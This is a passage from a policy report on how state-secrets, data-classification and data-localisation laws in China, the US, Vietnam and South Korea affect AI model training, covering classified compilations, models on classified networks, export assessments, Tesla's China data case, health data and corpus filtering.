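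Other measures encourage developers to buy data or offer a model in exchange for it, and support quality ratings, record-keeping and mediation of disputes. One would shift some attention from training data to output by letting developers reduce or avoid liability if they showed that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent illegal answers. Lin had proposed going further, with lenient rules for training data and strict ones for output. That approach is easier to apply to censorship than to secrecy, because an output filter can look for banned slogans but could catch a confidential shipping figure only if it had been given the figure.

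The draft does not mention general, important or core data. Its last measure requires everyone involved to comply with the Data Security Law, so companies that hold important data would keep their existing duties. In any case, the opinions would be a policy document and could not override a law or a State Council regulation.

The measures address what happens to a model when its training data turns out to be a problem, which the network data regulation leaves open. Under the ninth measure, a company that discovers a compliance problem after building a model would have to accept legal liability but could still hold rights in the model, provided that this broke no law. Regulators could also treat a certificate from a data property register as evidence that the data's buyer had been careful, and reduce the buyer's liability.

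Suppose a developer buys street video with such a certificate, trains a driving model on it and then learns that the seller failed to declare the video as important data. The certificate would help show that the developer acted in good faith, although it records who owns the video, not how sensitive it is. The developer could probably keep its rights in the model, but the draft has no rule on whether the developer could publish the weights or send them abroad.

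## State secrets and secrecy by compilation

State secrets rank above core data, and secrecy law comes much closer to a ban on training than the rules for graded data do. China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) forbids unlawfully copying, recording or storing a state secret, and forbids storing or processing one on a computer system not meant for secrets. A developer that added a secret document to a training corpus on ordinary servers would break the law regardless of what the model learned from it.

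The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets, in translation, as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests". The state must identify them through legal procedures and restrict them to a limited number of people for a limited time. They can concern the economy, science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. The law classifies them as top secret, secret or confidential, according to how much harm a leak would do. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the old definition, whose ambiguity gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute.

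### How a state secret differs from core data

Officials decide what counts as a state secret. Central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels, and city-level bodies only at the lower two. The official handling the matter proposes a level, a duration and a list of people allowed to know the secret, and a designated officer approves them. For core data, by contrast, the company usually makes the first judgement from its own data inventory.

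A secret document must also carry a mark, even if it is an electronic file. Under the State Council's implementing regulations for the law, the mark shows the level and duration of secrecy, and if marking is impossible, the classifying body must give written notice to everyone entitled to know the secret. A developer can therefore recognise an intact secret document far more easily than a graded brain scan, although the mark does not help once someone has retyped a paragraph of the document into a web forum.

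| | State secret (China) | Core data (China) | Classified information (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Authorised state bodies and organisations | The company proposes, the regulator confirms | The president, agency heads and officials with written authority |
| Marking | Compulsory, with level and duration | Catalogue entry; labels encouraged | Compulsory, with level, classifier, reason and end date |
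| Main penalty | Discipline or criminal prosecution | Fine of up to 10 million yuan, loss of licence | Discipline or loss of access; prosecution under separate statutes |

The boundary is less clear than it appears in the table. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, expect regulators to treat data on critical minerals and supply-chain chokepoints as important data, if the state has not already classified it as secret. When investigators suspect a leak, they can ask the secrecy authorities to determine whether the material was a state secret, and at what level. A company may therefore learn whether an unmarked record is a state secret only after sharing it.

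The revised law also mentions work secrets, which are matters that state bodies produce or obtain in their work that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. An unannounced plan to reorganise a city's hospitals might be one. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* compares them to "controlled unclassified information" in the United States and argues that the duties fall mainly on government staff. The law leaves the details to separate rules, and the implementing regulations provide for discipline, not prosecution, for a serious leak.

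### The American limit to government information

The main American classification rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009 and which appears on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. An official may classify information only if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that the official can identify or describe. The information must also fall within one of eight subject categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources. The classification levels are top secret, secret and confidential.

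Another condition matters more for AI. The order lets officials classify only information that the United States government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. The order's definition of "information" repeats this limit. If a private company photographs a naval base from its own satellite and sells the pictures, an official cannot classify them under the order, however revealing they are. The same goes for a corpus that a developer collects from the web with its own money. Nuclear-weapons information is an exception, because atomic energy law makes it secret no matter who produces it.

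The limit depends on where information came from and who controls it, so moving a document to a private server does not lift its classification. Suppose a web crawler picks up a stolen diplomatic cable. The copy in the corpus is still classified because the government produced the cable and the order provides that unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify it. However, the order's sanctions apply only to government staff and to contractors, licensees and grant recipients. Punishing any other developer for keeping the cable would require a separate criminal statute.

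Chinese law has no comparable ownership condition. Its duty of secrecy covers companies and citizens as well as officials. An internet company that finds a suspected secret among its users' posts must stop transmitting it, keep records and report it. The implementing regulations do place one limit on classifying bodies, which may not make a state secret of anything that the law requires them to publish.

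### When a collection becomes secret

Classification by compilation means treating a collection as secret even though no single item in it is. The American order permits this if the compiled information "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not reveal and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. For example, the delivery address on one order of aircraft tyres reveals little, but ten years of such addresses might show which airfields the air force would use in a war.

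China's 2024 revision of its state secrets law added a provision on the same problem, requiring secrecy authorities to work with other departments to prevent leaks caused by aggregating or linking data. State bodies and organisations that handle secrets must also strengthen the protection of data that counts as a state secret once aggregated or linked, a duty described in Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* expects a monitoring system that spans several departments.

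The American clause gives an official the power to classify a collection and sets a test for doing so. The Chinese provision treats some collections as already secret and requires their holders to protect them, but it has no test for whether a collection reveals a new association, and it doesn't explain how a company would know that its data had become secret. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, told NBC Chicago that the Chinese provision adds to worries about breaking secrecy law by accident. He also said that the authorities had applied the idea of a state secret to seemingly harmless situations before, and that foreign companies had stayed.

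### Whether a web corpus is a compilation

Most items in a web-scale corpus are unclassified. However, some combinations of its billions of documents presumably reveal facts about weapons or military plans that no single document reveals, and disclosing those facts could damage national security. It therefore seems that an official could classify the corpus. The argument for classifying the trained model seems even stronger, because training connects facts from different documents and a user can retrieve the result by asking a question.

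The corpus is the weaker candidate because it contains the pieces without connecting them. A notice about dredging a harbour and a contract for heavy mooring equipment may be a billion pages apart, and nobody could read enough of the corpus to notice that they concern the same pier, so it is a stretch to say the corpus "reveals" anything. An analyst's blog post in the corpus may also have made the connection already, in which case an individual item reveals it and the clause does not apply.

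A model may well reveal the connection. It may have learned the connection during training, so that the weights hold it in some form, or it may have learned only the separate facts and combine them when a user asks. In the second case the connection doesn't exist until the model produces its answer, so the answer is the natural thing to classify.

Other parts of the American order also favour classifying particular answers over whole models. An official could describe the damage from disclosing where a submarine will dock, but would find this much harder for weights that mostly encode grammar, recipes and programming. The order forbids classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Where classified information makes up a small part of a document, officials should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate.

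But most American cases can be settled first by asking who compiled the collection. A compilation must meet the order's ordinary standards, including the rule that only government information can be classified. A developer that builds a general-purpose model for its own business doesn't produce the corpus or the weights for the government. If the navy hires the same developer to assemble shipping records into a database, the developer produces that database for the government, and an official can classify it. If the navy only buys access to the developer's ordinary chatbot, the government wouldn't gain control of the original weights.

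Many frontier developers are government contractors. A contractor that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This duty could cover a discovery that a developer makes while testing a model for the Pentagon. The duty probably doesn't cover what the developer learns from its own commercial models, because of how the order defines information.

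In China the identity of the compiler matters less. The duty to protect aggregated data falls on state bodies and organisations involved with state secrets, so it seems to exclude an AI company that does no such work. However, the ban on unlawfully storing secrets applies to everyone. If the secrecy authorities determined that a company's collection was a state secret, the company could hardly keep using it for training on ordinary servers.

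Under the American order, an agency may classify a compilation even if others could assemble it from public information. The air force, for example, may classify its own list of wartime airfields even if a journalist could produce the same list from public tyre orders. The classification stops air force staff from handing over or confirming the list, but the journalist can still publish hers. The order is stricter about information that the government has properly declassified and released. An agency may reclassify such information only if, among other things, it can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. No official could recover a public web crawl that thousands of people have copied.

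The damage from disclosing the list also depends on how hard it is to assemble again. A leak saves an adversary a year if the work takes a team of specialists that long, but very little if a model can do it in an afternoon. Better models therefore make more compilations sensitive, because they find more connections. They also weaken the case for classifying any particular compilation, because an adversary with a similar model could repeat the work.

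### A correct answer from public records

Suppose the US Navy plans to base missile submarines at a small commercial port from next April. The date is classified. A private developer has trained a model only on public shipping, satellite and procurement records. These include pictures of dredging, a contract for unusually strong moorings and tracking data that shows ferries moving to another berth. When a user asks which port will receive the submarines and when, the model answers correctly.

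Under the American order, the developer does not hold classified information, because its model produced the answer without the government's involvement and from material the government does not control. The answer also does not restate the navy's plan, because the model never had it. The plan remains classified, and a naval officer who confirmed the date to the user would disclose a secret.

Suppose a naval analyst then runs the same model on a government computer and gets the same sentence. The government has now produced the information. If the navy's classification guide, which lists the facts its staff must treat as secret, covers basing dates, the analyst must mark the sentence as classified. Whether the same model output is classified can therefore depend on who generates it.

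The developer could try to block such answers, but it would need to know which ones are right. If a filter blocked questions about this port and no other, users would know where to look. The navy could tell the secret to the developer's cleared staff, who might design a less obvious filter, perhaps one that blocks all questions about future naval bases. That filter would also block questions from journalists and historians, and it would not affect other developers' models.

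Something fairly close to the thought experiment has happened. According to Asia Society's *China 5*, MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, reportedly used AI to combine satellite images, aircraft transponder signals and ship-tracking data to follow American aircraft carrier groups before operations against Iran in 2026. The United States may well have classified the ships' positions, but its classification order gave it no power to classify an analysis that a Chinese company had made from sources outside the government's control.

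China has pursued people for what others might infer from their records. In late 2021, a man named Luo illegally flew a camera drone and took many sharp pictures of an aircraft carrier. Global Times' *China's secrecy authority warns of AI-, drone-related leak risks* (2026) reports the secrecy authority's view that the pictures made it easy to infer secrets such as the ship's construction progress and the parameters of sensitive equipment. Luo received a one-year prison sentence, according to ABC 17 News' *China warns ‘military fans’ they could face prison for posting photos online*. The case shows that privately made, unmarked records can lead to prison, and a Chinese developer whose model revealed the date of a Chinese submarine deployment would have good reason to worry. It does not show that China would punish inference from public records, since Luo broke the law to get the pictures.

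### Models on classified networks

States also deploy models on classified networks. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by 28 August the move was complete and Venado was running OpenAI's o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) gives the purpose as national security research.

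Under a 2024 deal, Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir software and Amazon cloud services. It was one of the only language models approved there until Anthropic's dispute with the department, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the department signed agreements on 1 May with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

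In deployments like these, a model can read a secret report that a user gives it, but its weights do not change. In 2026 the Pentagon was planning to go further and train models on such reports. According to The Decoder, the department would combine a copy of a company's model with classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, in accredited data centres. It would first test the models on unclassified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, and company staff would see classified material only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

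China's published guidance for government offices is more cautious. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) tell departments to keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models. Departments must also guard against leaks that arise when sensitive data is aggregated and correlated, and manage secrecy from the selection of a model through its training and retirement. The guidelines allow models in classified systems, but call for their use to advance "steadily" under the national secrecy authority's requirements.

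### The status of the resulting weights

Running a model on a classified network, without training it there, leaves its weights the same as those of the copy outside. The secret reports that users enter are classified, and so are answers that repeat their contents, but nothing in the American order makes OpenAI's commercial copy of o3 classified merely because Los Alamos runs another copy. The laboratory may still have to treat the disk holding its copy as classified equipment, since the disk has been connected to a machine that holds classified information.

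The order doesn't mention weights trained on classified data. The closest rule is on derivative classification, which covers "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form information that is already classified". Weights that let a user recover the contents of a secret report arguably hold those contents in a new form. The order defines information regardless of its physical form, so it doesn't matter that the weights are numbers. On this reading, whoever trains the model must list the classified sources and carry over their markings, including the latest declassification date among them. The weights would normally need the highest classification level found in the training data.

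Officials will probably treat a model trained on classified intelligence reports as entirely classified, even if most of what it learned is harmless. It would be very hard to prove that no prompt could extract a secret, and the person signing the release would be responsible for a mistake. This would be true even if the model had learned only the reports' format, or a better way of weighing conflicting evidence, and its weights contained no classified information.

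China's implementing regulations would probably lead to a similar result. They require state bodies and organisations to classify new material that summarises, edits together or elaborates on existing secrets at the same level as its source. The rule was not written for model weights either, but it seems to cover a model that can summarise secret reports from memory. Chinese export rules raise a related question about weights trained on graded data that is not secret.

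Weights also fit badly into a system designed for documents. The American order requires agencies to indicate which portions of a classified document are secret, so that someone can release the rest. Nobody can mark the portion of a neural network that holds one battlefield assessment. To release an unclassified version, the Pentagon would probably have to go back to the original model and train it again without the classified data.

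Access inside the government is a more immediate problem. Even people with a top-secret clearance are allowed to see only what they need for their work. A document database can check each user's permissions before it opens a file, but a model trained on all the files might repeat a naval secret to an army analyst who doesn't need it. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy at Google and OpenAI, has warned of this kind of leak within government. The Pentagon could train a separate copy for each group of users, but this would cost more and leave each model with less data. Alternatively, it could keep the most restricted reports out of training and let the model look them up only for users with permission.

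The training would also restrict the developer's access to a version of its own model. The developer could keep and go on selling the original weights, since they would contain nothing from the classified data. The Pentagon would control the retrained copy, so the rule that only government information can be classified would no longer prevent it from being classified. Even if the contract gave the developer intellectual property rights in that copy, its engineers could not inspect the weights without clearance, and they could not take the weights back to the company or use the copy's classified answers to train a commercial model.

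## Data that must stay in the country

Data localisation law requires the holder of data to store it in the country or get approval before sending it abroad. The data need not be secret, and access need not be limited to cleared people, as it is under secrecy law. For example, hundreds of engineers in Shanghai may work with street video that their company can't send to its head office abroad.

Localisation takes three main forms, and a state may apply more than one to the same records.

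- A storage rule makes the holder keep data on domestic servers, as China does with patient records. If the law asks only for a domestic copy, a second copy can go abroad and a foreign developer can train on it.
- An approval rule lets data leave once officials have examined the transfer. China applies this to important data.
- An access ban names foreign countries and shuts out their governments, companies and residents. Under the American version, a Chinese company's laboratory in London can't buy a large set of American medical records, even if they never leave a server in Virginia.

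No state requires all data to stay in the country. According to Hong Yanqing's 2022 slides on export assessments, states usually restrict personal data and the records of particular industries, such as health data in Australia, maps in South Korea and electronic payments in Turkey.

### Place and nationality before content

Suppose a group of Chinese hospitals holds two million chest X-rays that can't leave the country without approval. A developer in Hangzhou can train on them as before, if the hospitals agree. An American developer with a Chinese subsidiary can do the same if it has enough computers and staff in China. A developer in Toronto with no Chinese operation has to apply for export approval, find a partner or do without the X-rays.

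The rule therefore removes the X-rays from only one of the three corpora. It changes where the American company trains but does not affect the Hangzhou company. Because at least one model still learns from the X-rays, a state that wanted to prevent this entirely would need a different rule, though this one may satisfy a state that mainly wants its own companies to benefit.

Content changes later and indirectly. The American company may end up with a Chinese model trained on data from Chinese patients and a global model trained without it.

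### How China assesses an export

A company must apply for a security assessment to export any important data or a large amount of personal information. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) gives the current limits for personal information as one million ordinary records or 10,000 sensitive ones exported since 1 January. Smaller transfers of personal information usually need only a standard contract or a certificate, and some need neither. The company can't split a dataset to stay under a limit.

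The Measures for the Security Assessment of Outbound Data Transfers (2022) set out the procedure. The company first makes its own assessment of whether the export, and what the foreign recipient will do with the data, are lawful, legitimate and necessary. It also considers how much data is involved, how sensitive it is and whether the recipient can protect it. It then applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national agency decides. Morrison Foerster's *China’s New CBDT Regime*, a review of the cross-border rules after their first year, reports that decisions took under 30 working days on average, against a legal limit of 45.

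Necessity is probably the hardest of these tests for an AI developer to pass. A clinical trial has a protocol that lists the measurements it needs, so an official can check the application against it. A developer of a general-purpose model wants the whole archive because it doesn't know in advance which records will help. Approval is also tied to a purpose. A carmaker with permission to send crash footage to Germany for repair analysis would have to apply again before its German engineers trained a model on the footage.

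Data can count as exported even while it is stored in the country. In an interview with Wenhui Bao (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, Wang Rongming explained that the official guidance covers data that a company sends abroad and data that stays on a Chinese server but is queried, retrieved or downloaded by someone abroad.

### What the approval figures show

By March 2025 the agency had completed 298 assessments, of which 44 involved important data, according to MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025). Of those 44, 37 (84%) passed. The 44 applications covered 509 data items, of which the agency approved 325 (64%).

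The two rates differ because an application can pass even if some of its items are rejected. If the seven failed applications were of average size, with about 12 items each, they would account for roughly 80 of the 184 rejected items. The other hundred or so would have been in applications that passed. But the agency hasn't published that breakdown, and the seven may have been unusually large.

Across all kinds of data exports, more than 90% of applications passed in 2024. Wang Qi, a deputy director at the agency, said most of the failed applications lacked the consent of the people in the records (Chik, *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*, South China Morning Post). Only a few failed because exporting important data wasn't necessary enough or posed a security risk. So applications usually failed because of privacy law rather than the data's grade.

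The March 2025 figures appear to be the latest official ones that separate out important data. There were already few new cases by then. MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025) reports only 13 more completed assessments since the end of 2024, and Morrison Foerster reports that monthly applications and filings had fallen by half or more after the government relaxed the rules in March 2024. New kinds of data are still occasionally assessed. In May 2026 Hainan province announced the country's first completed assessment of satellite remote-sensing data. CGTN's *China completes first remote sensing data export security review* (2026) lists overlapping rules and uncertainty about the data's sensitivity among the reasons it had taken so long.

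The 84% pass rate covers only companies that thought an application worth making, so it can make the system look more permissive than it is. Only 37 applications succeeded in two and a half years, a very small number for an economy of China's size. Companies that expect a refusal, or find the paperwork too burdensome, train their models in China or drop the project, and the pass rate doesn't include them.

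Other companies don't apply because no regulator has notified them that their data is important. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* warns that companies may export important data without realising it because designations are so patchy. Many companies may not have feared punishment enough to check. Morrison Foerster found that the agency had issued no penalties in the first 14 months of the relaxed regime, although the firm expected that to change.

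The totals also aren't broken down by purpose, so they don't show how many applicants wanted to train AI. An "item" has no fixed size and could be a table of spare-part orders or ten years of video.

### Exemptions in the free trade zones

Since March 2024, free trade zones have been able to write "negative lists" of the data that needs an assessment or another formal procedure before export. Companies in a zone can export data that is not on its list without these procedures. Five zones had lists by mid-2025, covering 17 sectors, and zones may borrow from one another's lists. Beijing has since begun applying its list to companies registered anywhere in the city, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai expands application of negative list for outbound data transfers* (2026) announced the same step in April 2026.

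The AI section of Beijing's 2024 list raises the limits for sensitive personal information in audio, images and text that a company exports to train models, develop algorithms or test products. This exemption is the source of the 100,000-person threshold mentioned earlier. The exemption doesn't cover video, and companies must still file to confirm that their data is off the list.

The exemption may help Chinese developers more than foreign ones. According to Geopolitechs, American export controls on advanced chips leave companies in China short of computing power for large language models. One workaround is to send the training data abroad, train there and bring the parameters back. Strict Chinese rules on data exports hinder this workaround, adding to the limits that the chip controls place on these companies.

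The exemption doesn't cover important data, which still needs an assessment. In Beijing, medical records become important data once they cover 100,000 people, which is also where the exemption ends. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) adds road signs to the faces and licence plates that make car video important data, unless the company has processed them as national rules require. This makes car video even harder to export for training, because a driving model can do without faces but has to learn road signs.

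The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Releases Its 3.0 Plan for Comprehensive Supporting Reforms* (2026) lists AI, healthcare and connected vehicles among its six priority sectors, so the city may go further.

### Tesla between two governments

Tesla trains its driver-assistance software largely on video recorded by customers' cars. In May 2021 the company announced that it would store its Chinese data locally, and it completed a data centre in Shanghai that October, according to a timeline from Sina (2026). Its China team then spent years asking regulators for permission to export the data, Madhyamam reports. A pilot scheme in Lingang, the district where Tesla has its factory, let companies export certain data without further assessment, but it didn't resolve Tesla's request.

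By 2024 Tesla was considering a data centre in China to train the software there. According to Quartz, it was unclear whether the company had given up on exporting the data or was preparing for both outcomes. Training in China was also difficult because American export controls limited the chips available for large computing centres there. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said his China team was having trouble getting enough good training data (Fortune, 2025). He blamed China for not letting the video out of the country and the United States for not letting Tesla do the training in China.

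Tesla released city driving features in China the next month anyway. In a social media post quoted by EVMagz, Musk said the company had used public internet video of Chinese roads and signs to train the software in simulation. Tesla soon suspended the release while it waited for regulatory approval.

In February 2026 Tesla opened an AI training centre in Lingang. According to Electrek, Grace Tao, a Tesla vice president, said it had "sufficient computing power" to develop assisted driving but gave no figures. There is some reason to doubt her claim, because in May Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car-news site that is careless with dates, described the centre as short of chips. The US had by then authorised exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, but the site reported that China had yet to give final approval. In August CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Hurdles in China & Secrecy in Europe* (2026) reported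 that analysts still saw data regulation as a core obstacle. That month, according to TechNode, a Tesla insider denied rumours that the company had emptied its Shanghai data centre.

On 4 December 2026 Tesla began rolling out city driving again. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report, describes software that handles intersections and responds to pedestrians and cyclists under the driver's supervision. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) reports that only cars with Tesla's newer hardware qualify, that drivers must take over at motorway tolls, and that the rollout doesn't prove regulators have granted the broader approval Musk hopes to get this month.

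The case fits the general pattern well. After five years the video is still in China, and Tesla trains there. BYD and the brands that work with Huawei, which did not need to move data across a border, expanded their own city driving features while Tesla waited.

Tesla's case is weaker evidence of how much the data rules hinder companies. Tesla also needed approval for the software as a product, and would have needed it even if all its video had been in Texas. It is also unclear how much the Lingang centre contributed to the December software, since Reuters couldn't establish which version Chinese drivers were getting.

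### Health data for AI

Tesla mostly had to deal with one kind of record. Health data can fall under several export regimes at once, as the Atlantic Council explains in its June 2026 report. In a hypothetical case, a foreign drug company wants to train a model to predict which lung-cancer patients will respond to a treatment. Five Chinese hospitals have scans, clinical notes and genome sequences for 120,000 patients and are willing to help.

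The records are sensitive personal information, so each patient must consent separately to the export after learning who the foreign recipient is and what it will do with the data. Relying on a general research consent is risky. In a 2024 case that didn't involve health data, a Chinese court held that agreeing to a long privacy policy was not separate consent. If the company later wants to use the records for a different model, it may have to ask all 120,000 patients again.

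The collection is probably also important data, because it is large and links several hospitals. The Atlantic Council lists AI training datasets built from sensitive health information among the collections more likely to qualify. If regulators take the same view, preparing records for training can itself help move them into a higher grade. The hospitals would then need to pass the Cyberspace Administration's assessment.

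The genome sequences also fall under a third regime, the rules on human genetic resources. Foreign companies can't collect or store this material in China, and nobody may sell it. To work with it, a foreign company needs a Chinese partner and authorisation from the health authorities. A Chinese institution that shares the data must file a risk assessment and a backup copy. Approval from the health authorities doesn't guarantee approval from the Cyberspace Administration, or vice versa.

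The company could simplify matters by leaving out the sequences, since scans and clinical notes fall outside the genetic rules unless they contain gene information. But the prediction may not be possible without them, and the other two regimes would still apply.

Some data does leave the country. The first export approved under the assessment system, in January 2023, was for a cancer research collaboration, and the Atlantic Council sees growing official support for joint work in oncology and drug trials. Draft rules of May 2026 would give ethics committees more of the oversight of lower-risk genetic research. These channels suit a trial with a few hundred patients and a fixed protocol better than they suit a developer who wants an archive.

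The Atlantic Council expects the system to produce "China-for-China" health AI, in which foreign firms build separate models and infrastructure for the Chinese market. It advises these firms to assume that much of their sensitive health and training data will have to stay in China. The forecast matches what Tesla ended up doing with cars.

### Vietnam, South Korea and the United States

Vietnam has come closest to copying China's terms for classifying data. Its Data Law, in force since July 2025, defines important data as data that may affect defence, security, foreign affairs, the wider economy, social stability or public health. Core data is important data that directly affects these areas. Both must appear on lists issued by the prime minister, so a Vietnamese company can consult a published list, while Chinese companies often have to judge for themselves how their data should be classified.

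The Vietnamese law is also unusually clear that a cross-border transfer includes a Vietnamese organisation's use of a platform outside the country to process data. A hospital in Hanoi that trained a model on patient records using a rented cluster in Singapore would be making a transfer, even if no foreigner looked at the records.

South Korea's National Network Security Framework, which the National Intelligence Service published in 2025, grades the information of government and public bodies as classified, sensitive or open. It restricts the movement of data out of the government network rather than out of the country. Agencies had long kept their work computers apart from the internet, which also cut them off from commercial AI and cloud services. The three levels let them relax that separation for less sensitive work. The framework is one of the few data classification schemes that was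 meant to increase the use of AI. It has little to do with the data private companies train on.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. As issued, it names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans and genomic data on more than 100, counted over a year, even if names are removed or the records are encrypted. American companies may not sell or license such data to those countries or to people and companies tied to them. American companies may hire these people or buy services from them only under set security requirements, and any deal that gives them access to bulk genomic data is banned.

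| | Data covered | Boundary | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Important data, large volumes of personal information | National border, including remote access | Allowed at home; abroad after assessment |
| Vietnam | Core and important data on official lists | National border, including foreign platforms | Allowed at home; abroad through a transfer procedure |
| South Korea | Information held by public bodies | Government network | Depends on the level and the system |
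| United States | Bulk sensitive personal data, some government-related data | The recipient's ties to named countries | Allowed at home and in most countries; closed or restricted to the named ones |

The American rule sorts developers by nationality more openly than China's does. A British laboratory can buy 50,000 American patient records for training if it promises by contract not to pass them on to the named countries, while a Chinese laboratory needs a special licence to buy them.

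### Three ways around the border

Much of the training data for general-purpose models is on the public web, and foreign developers copied it long ago. China's assessment applies when a company collects or produces data in its Chinese operations and provides it abroad, so a crawler in Oregon that downloads a public page from a Chinese forum does not trigger it. The American rule goes further and excludes data that is lawfully available on open websites.

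This objection is right about public text but much weaker for closed records. Tesla, for example, can use internet video to teach a model what Chinese road signs look like, but the video doesn't include a record of the driver's steering and braking, which Tesla's own cars can supply. Localisation therefore matters least for chatbots and most for models that need records from hospitals, factories and cars.

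A developer can move its computing to the data, as Tesla did with its centre in Lingang. But remote access counts as export, so engineers in Texas can't simply log in to a Chinese server and check the footage for mistakes. The developer needs people in China who can do that, and enough chips for them to use.

A company that wants to fine-tune its best model on Chinese hospital records also must either put the weights in a Chinese data centre or start from a weaker model. An American frontier developer might well refuse to expose its most valuable asset in this way, and its government might not allow it. For such a developer, the data is legally usable but inaccessible in practice. A carmaker with a factory in Shanghai, by contrast, has already accepted much of this exposure.

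The third way around the restriction is to export what a model has learned and keep the records in the country. In federated learning, a coordinator sends the same model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the weights, so the records never leave the hospital. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it out again, until the model stops improving. The Atlantic Council recommends this method to foreign companies, along with synthetic data and secure research facilities where scientists can analyse records without removing them.

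Federated learning defeats the purpose of localisation if the state wanted to stop foreigners from benefiting from the data, but it may work rather well if the aim was to prevent leaks. An attacker can still sometimes reconstruct individual records from the model changes that hospitals share. Hospitals can reduce this risk by adding random noise to their changes or by combining them before anyone sees them, though this usually makes the model less accurate or training slower.

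The law is less clear on whether the weight changes can cross the border. China's definition of data covers any electronic record of information, which arguably includes a file of weight changes, but a regulator would have trouble saying which patients the file concerned. The American rule addresses the question more directly, with the example of a chatbot that was trained on Americans' bulk health records and can reproduce them when prompted. A company that knowingly licenses the chatbot to its Chinese parent makes a prohibited transfer of the records, even if it never sends the records themselves.

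## Finding graded data in a corpus and proving it was used

Even a strict ban on training with graded data would depend on developers recognising the data and on inspectors catching those who used it anyway. Both are hard because a frontier corpus can contain billions of documents and the finished model doesn't include a list of them.

### How developers filter a corpus

Developers usually start with the checks that take the least compute. They leave out whole sources, such as pirate sites, and search the rest for keywords. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, can then score each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

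Current filters mostly target things other than graded data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of a new language model removed duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal information. The developer plans to add filters for individual harms later.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered about 410 million web documents to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model drew up a list of 6,178 terms from papers that experts had labelled as hazardous, and 8.42% of the documents contained at least two of them. In one version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed these documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so computation is not the main obstacle.

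False positives are a bigger problem. In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. Such documents are much rarer on the open web, so a much smaller share of the flags there would be correct.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and one in 10 million, or 1,000 in total, is graded. An excellent classifier might catch 99% of the graded documents and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others. It would then find 990 graded documents but also flag about 10 million ungraded ones, so roughly one flag in 10,000 would be correct. A second classifier or a narrower search can improve that ratio.

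| Method | Graded documents found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, whole corpus | 990 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second classifier on everything the first one flagged | 980 | 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| One classifier on 10 million documents from suspect sources | 990 | 10,000 | 1 in 11 |

At one minute per flag, one person working full-time could check the 11,000 left by the second classifier in about five weeks, while checking 10 million would take more than 80 years. The second row assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but both would probably wrongly flag the same documents, such as published harbour charts that look like restricted ones.

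The third row applies only if the developer knows which sources hold all the graded documents. The developer could then also skip the classifier and exclude those sources entirely, which would remove 0.1% of the corpus. This is probably the best method for a hospital archive or a mapping company's database, but it doesn't remove copies that someone has posted elsewhere.

A developer may not mind the false alarms. It can delete all 10 million flagged documents and still keep 99.9% of its corpus, although the losses will be concentrated in fields such as medicine and mapping. But an official who wants to investigate each flag has to review all 10 million documents.

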